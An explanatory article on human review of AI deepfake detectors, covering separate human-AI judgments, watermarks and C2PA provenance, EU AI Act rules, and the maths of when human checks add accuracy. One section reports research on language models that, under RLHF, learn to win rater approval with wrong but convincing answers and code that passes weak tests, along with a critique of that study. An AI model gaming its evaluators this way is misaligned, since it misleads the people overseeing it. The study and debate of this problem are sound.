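The two warnings, a distorted video and a written verdict, worked equally well for easy fakes. For harder ones, people who saw the distorted video were more accurate and more confident afterwards than people who read the verdict. They also revised their ratings more often, but not by larger amounts. People who were more confident in their first answers were less willing to revise them (a partial correlation of −0.39), but willingness to revise was unrelated to actual skill.

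The "model" in this experiment was always right, because the researchers took its verdicts from the true labels. The result therefore shows how well a distorted face persuades people, but not whether they would notice a mistaken warning. In a separate experiment, viewers caught 95% of distorted fakes, even when only one video in five was fake. If nearly everyone believes the warnings, viewers will be about as accurate as the software. Wrongly distorting a genuine video would make a real person look fake, and viewers might find that harder to question than a written warning.

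### Keeping the two judgments apart

Another response is to hide the AI's verdict from the person. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) propose that a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen either answer decides.

Berger and colleagues compared separate judgments with ordinary advice on ten datasets, with more than 41,000 human judgments on subjects from skin cancer to fake hotel reviews. Separate judgments did better on all ten, by 4.5 percentage points on average and by 4.6 on Groh and colleagues' deepfakes. On the deepfakes, the least skilled third of participants gained about 8 points and the most skilled third about 1. Berger and colleagues calculated these results by recombining answers that people had already given, so nobody has yet shown that the gain would hold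 in a working office.

Their analysis also shows why AI advice helps less than hoped. People who disagreed with an AI adopted its answer only 34% of the time when it was right, and gave up their own correct answer 20% of the time when it was wrong. If we treat these as a hit rate and a false alarm rate, people's sensitivity (d′) is about 0.4, and they lean strongly towards keeping their own answer (c of about 0.6).

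Adding a second person does not fix shared errors, because cases that mislead an AI are often hard for people too. When the first person had correctly rejected a wrong AI answer, the second person rejected it only 47% of the time.

### Rating a model's answers

Many developers train chat models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's answers, and a separate reward model learns to predict their judgments. Developers then train the chat model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If the raters tend to miss some kind of error, this training can make that error more common.

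In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported that language models can learn to mislead people through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, with the story in front of them, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. The evaluators didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

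| Task | Change in approval | Evaluators' errors, before and after training | Wrong answers approved, before and after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Questions, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose but correctness barely changed. In the second row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. They took slightly longer over the programs after training and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't trying less hard. Some of the new programs were harder to read and passed the few simple tests that evaluators wrote. One passed all of an evaluator's tests but only 27% of the full set, compared with 58% for the earlier model's program.

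Training a model on human approval resembles a forger making a dozen pictures and keeping the most convincing one. The training automatically favors outputs with errors that the people checking them tend to miss.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the original study's code and described serious faults. During training, the software had cut the stories so short that in 86% to 88% of examples the model couldn't have worked out the answer. The reward model had never received the story, so it could reward answers only for how convincing they sounded. In their rerun, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

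They then repeated the question task with a newer model and the full stories. Training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the gap between reward and correctness disappeared. They changed several things at once, tested only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the part with human evaluators. They don't dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in products trained on users' feedback.

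*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a response from Wen and colleagues. They stand by their claim and say that training software commonly cuts inputs short. They withheld the story from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check a long document.

The critique is convincing about how the misleading answers arose. A model that can't see the story can learn little except persuasion, so the experiment is weak evidence that ordinary RLHF has the same effect. It is still good evidence about the evaluators, who had the story and approved about two thirds of the wrong answers anyway. A developer who relies on approval ratings therefore needs to know how many errors the raters miss, and can find out by mixing in answers known to be wrong. It is better to check answers in a way that doesn't depend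 on how they look, such as running the full set of tests. When Wen and colleagues trained their models on correctness instead of approval, wrong answers misled evaluators far less often.

### Watermarks and provenance records

For images, the closest equivalent to running the tests is to look for a **watermark**, a pattern of tiny pixel changes that the generator adds and viewers can't see. A detection tool measures how closely an image fits the pattern and reports a watermark if the fit is too close to be explained by chance. Because the pattern is part of the picture, it can survive a screenshot. However, each company's tool usually looks only for that company's watermark.

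A **provenance record** is stored with the image file. Under the C2PA standard, marketed as Content Credentials, a camera or program records what made the image and how it was edited, calculates a hash of the image, and signs the record and the hash with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature. If somebody alters the image without adding to the record, the hash no longer matches. But a screenshot doesn't include the record, and some websites remove it when people upload pictures.

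A valid signature shows who signed the file and that it hasn't changed since, but not that the scene was real, because someone could use a signing camera to photograph a synthetic image on a screen. If a generator watermarks everything it edits, someone could ask it for a trivial change to a genuine photograph, then use the watermark on the edited copy to dismiss the original as fake.

Meta released a watermark called Content Seal in July 2026 with its generator Muse Image. The company said that the mark would survive cropping, compression, resizing and screenshots, according to Yildirim (2026), in *Meta's AI Detector Can't Detect Images It Generated Itself, Report Finds*. Reuters tested the checking tool on 40 Muse Image pictures. It recognised all 40 originals but missed 55% of them after reporters had cropped them to between a third and a half of their size, as Vyas and Davis (2026) report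 in *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own cropped* AI images. In other words, it recognised 18 of the 40 cropped pictures, or 45%. (Some accounts reversed the figure and gave 55% as the share recognised.)

Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping may remove the signal. Because the sample was only 40 images, the true rate for similar crops could be from about 30% to 60%. Siwei Lyu, who researches image forensics, told Reuters that resizing, heavy compression and editing can also weaken watermarks. Sarah Barrington, a researcher at Berkeley, said that catching even 90% of cases would be much better than catching none.

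#### What a missing mark proves

By Bayes' rule, finding no watermark multiplies the odds that an image is synthetic by the share of synthetic images without a mark, divided by the share of real images without one. The second share is close to 1 because nearly all real photographs lack a generator's watermark. Suppose a cropped picture is equally likely to be a photograph or a Muse Image product. At Reuters' 55% miss rate, finding no mark lowers the chance that it is synthetic from 50% to 35%. That is useful, but the picture could usually have come from any generator. If Muse Image made one in ten of the synthetic pictures that might turn up, finding no Meta watermark lowers the chance only to 49%. Even with an uncropped picture and a tool that never misses, the chance falls only to 47%.

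Finding a mark is therefore much stronger evidence than not finding one. Provenance records for genuine photographs could change this in places that control their sources. If 90% of the genuine pictures sent to a newspaper arrived with an intact camera record and synthetic ones never did, a missing record would multiply the odds that a picture is synthetic by ten. On the open web, few photographs carry a record, so a missing one is almost no evidence that a picture is synthetic.

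### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, relies on both marks and human checks. Article 50 requires companies that provide generators to mark their output as artificial in a way that software can detect. The marks must be effective and robust as far as is technically feasible, so it is unclear whether a watermark that often disappears when someone crops the picture would comply. The duty doesn't cover tools that only help with standard editing. Organisations that publish deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial, with lighter rules for art and satire. The disclosure duty doesn't apply to people acting privately, so it misses many of those who spread fakes.

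Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. These include some tools that police use to assess the reliability of evidence, so a detector used in a criminal investigation might qualify, but a platform's ordinary moderation software probably wouldn't. Companies must design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand their limits, stay aware of "automation bias" (the tendency to rely too much on a machine), override their output and stop them. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or bodies, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

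The evidence on images suggests that warning people about automation bias is not enough, because they also ignore good advice from AI. A general warning to be sceptical could make that worse. When Boyd and colleagues told people that their 90% accurate AI was right only 60% of the time, those people's accuracy was 62%, compared with 65% for people who knew the AI's true accuracy. Giving overseers an accurate error rate, measured on material like theirs, meets the aim of Article 14 better than a general caution.

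Under the original Act, both articles were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as law enforcement, and giving existing generators more time to add marks. Companies can find the dates that apply to them in the amended text.

### When a human check adds information

*AI-Generated Images* (2026), a study of how people interpret detectors' reasoning, argues that detectors should support human judgment because they far outperform people. This doesn't follow if the aim is accuracy, since combining a detector's judgment with a person's weaker judgment can give less accurate results than the detector alone.

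Berger and colleagues' procedure shows where the line falls. Suppose that each person is right with probability p and the tool with probability m, and that their errors are independent. The final answer is right with probability

pm + p²(1 − m) + (1 − p)pm

The first term covers cases where the first person and the tool are both right. In the second, the tool is wrong but both people are right. In the third, only the first person is wrong. Rearranging this shows that the people improve on the tool alone only if

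m < p² ÷ (p² + (1 − p)²)

The two people can overrule the tool only when they both disagree with it. The right-hand side is the chance that two people who agree are right, starting from even odds, so the people help only if their joint verdict is more reliable than the tool's.

| Accuracy of each person | People help only if the tool's accuracy is below |
| --- | --- |
| 55% | 60% |
| 65% | 78% |
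| 75% | 90% |
| 85% | 97% |

Groh and colleagues' participants were 66% accurate without help. If errors are independent, a majority vote between a model and two such people is more accurate than the model alone only when the model is less than 79% accurate. The model in that study was 78% accurate, so the two people would add almost nothing. Adding two of Tan and colleagues' lay participants (65% accurate) would slightly lower the accuracy of Gemini 3 Flash on evidence photographs (79%). An organisation may still want a person to be accountable for each decision, but it shouldn't expect that person to catch many errors by eye.

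The calculation treats every image as equally hard. People would be more useful where the tool is weak, such as on images from generators whose output Tan and colleagues' models mostly missed. A lay reviewer could catch many of those fakes, but would also reject about a third of real photographs.

Accuracy is also the wrong target when fakes are rare, because a reviewer who called every image real would score almost perfectly. Reviewers need to know roughly how common fakes are and how bad each kind of error is.

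Feedback is the easiest of these conditions to arrange. An organisation can slip items of known origin into the queue and tell reviewers afterwards whether they were right. The reviewers' answers also provide the error rates needed for the calculation.

The independence that the formula assumes is harder to achieve. Asking people for a verdict before they see the tool's stops them from copying it but doesn't remove shared blind spots, as the second judges' 47% shows. People and software are likely to share some blind spots when they look at the same pixels. A reviewer who checks who posted the picture, or whether the building in it exists, is more likely to catch what a detector missed.

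Reviewers also need a way to refer doubtful cases to a second reviewer. On Groh and colleagues' videos, the person and the model would disagree about 42% of the time, so 100 videos would need 142 human judgments if each disputed video got a second one. Berger and colleagues suggest giving the second judgment to the most skilled staff, who would then see only the disputed cases. But if the errors were independent, the person and the model would agree on a wrong answer for about 7% of the videos. Those videos would not be referred, so only checks on a random sample of agreed cases would reveal the errors. The second reviewer should also have more than the picture to work with, such as the original file or the authority to question the person who sent it.
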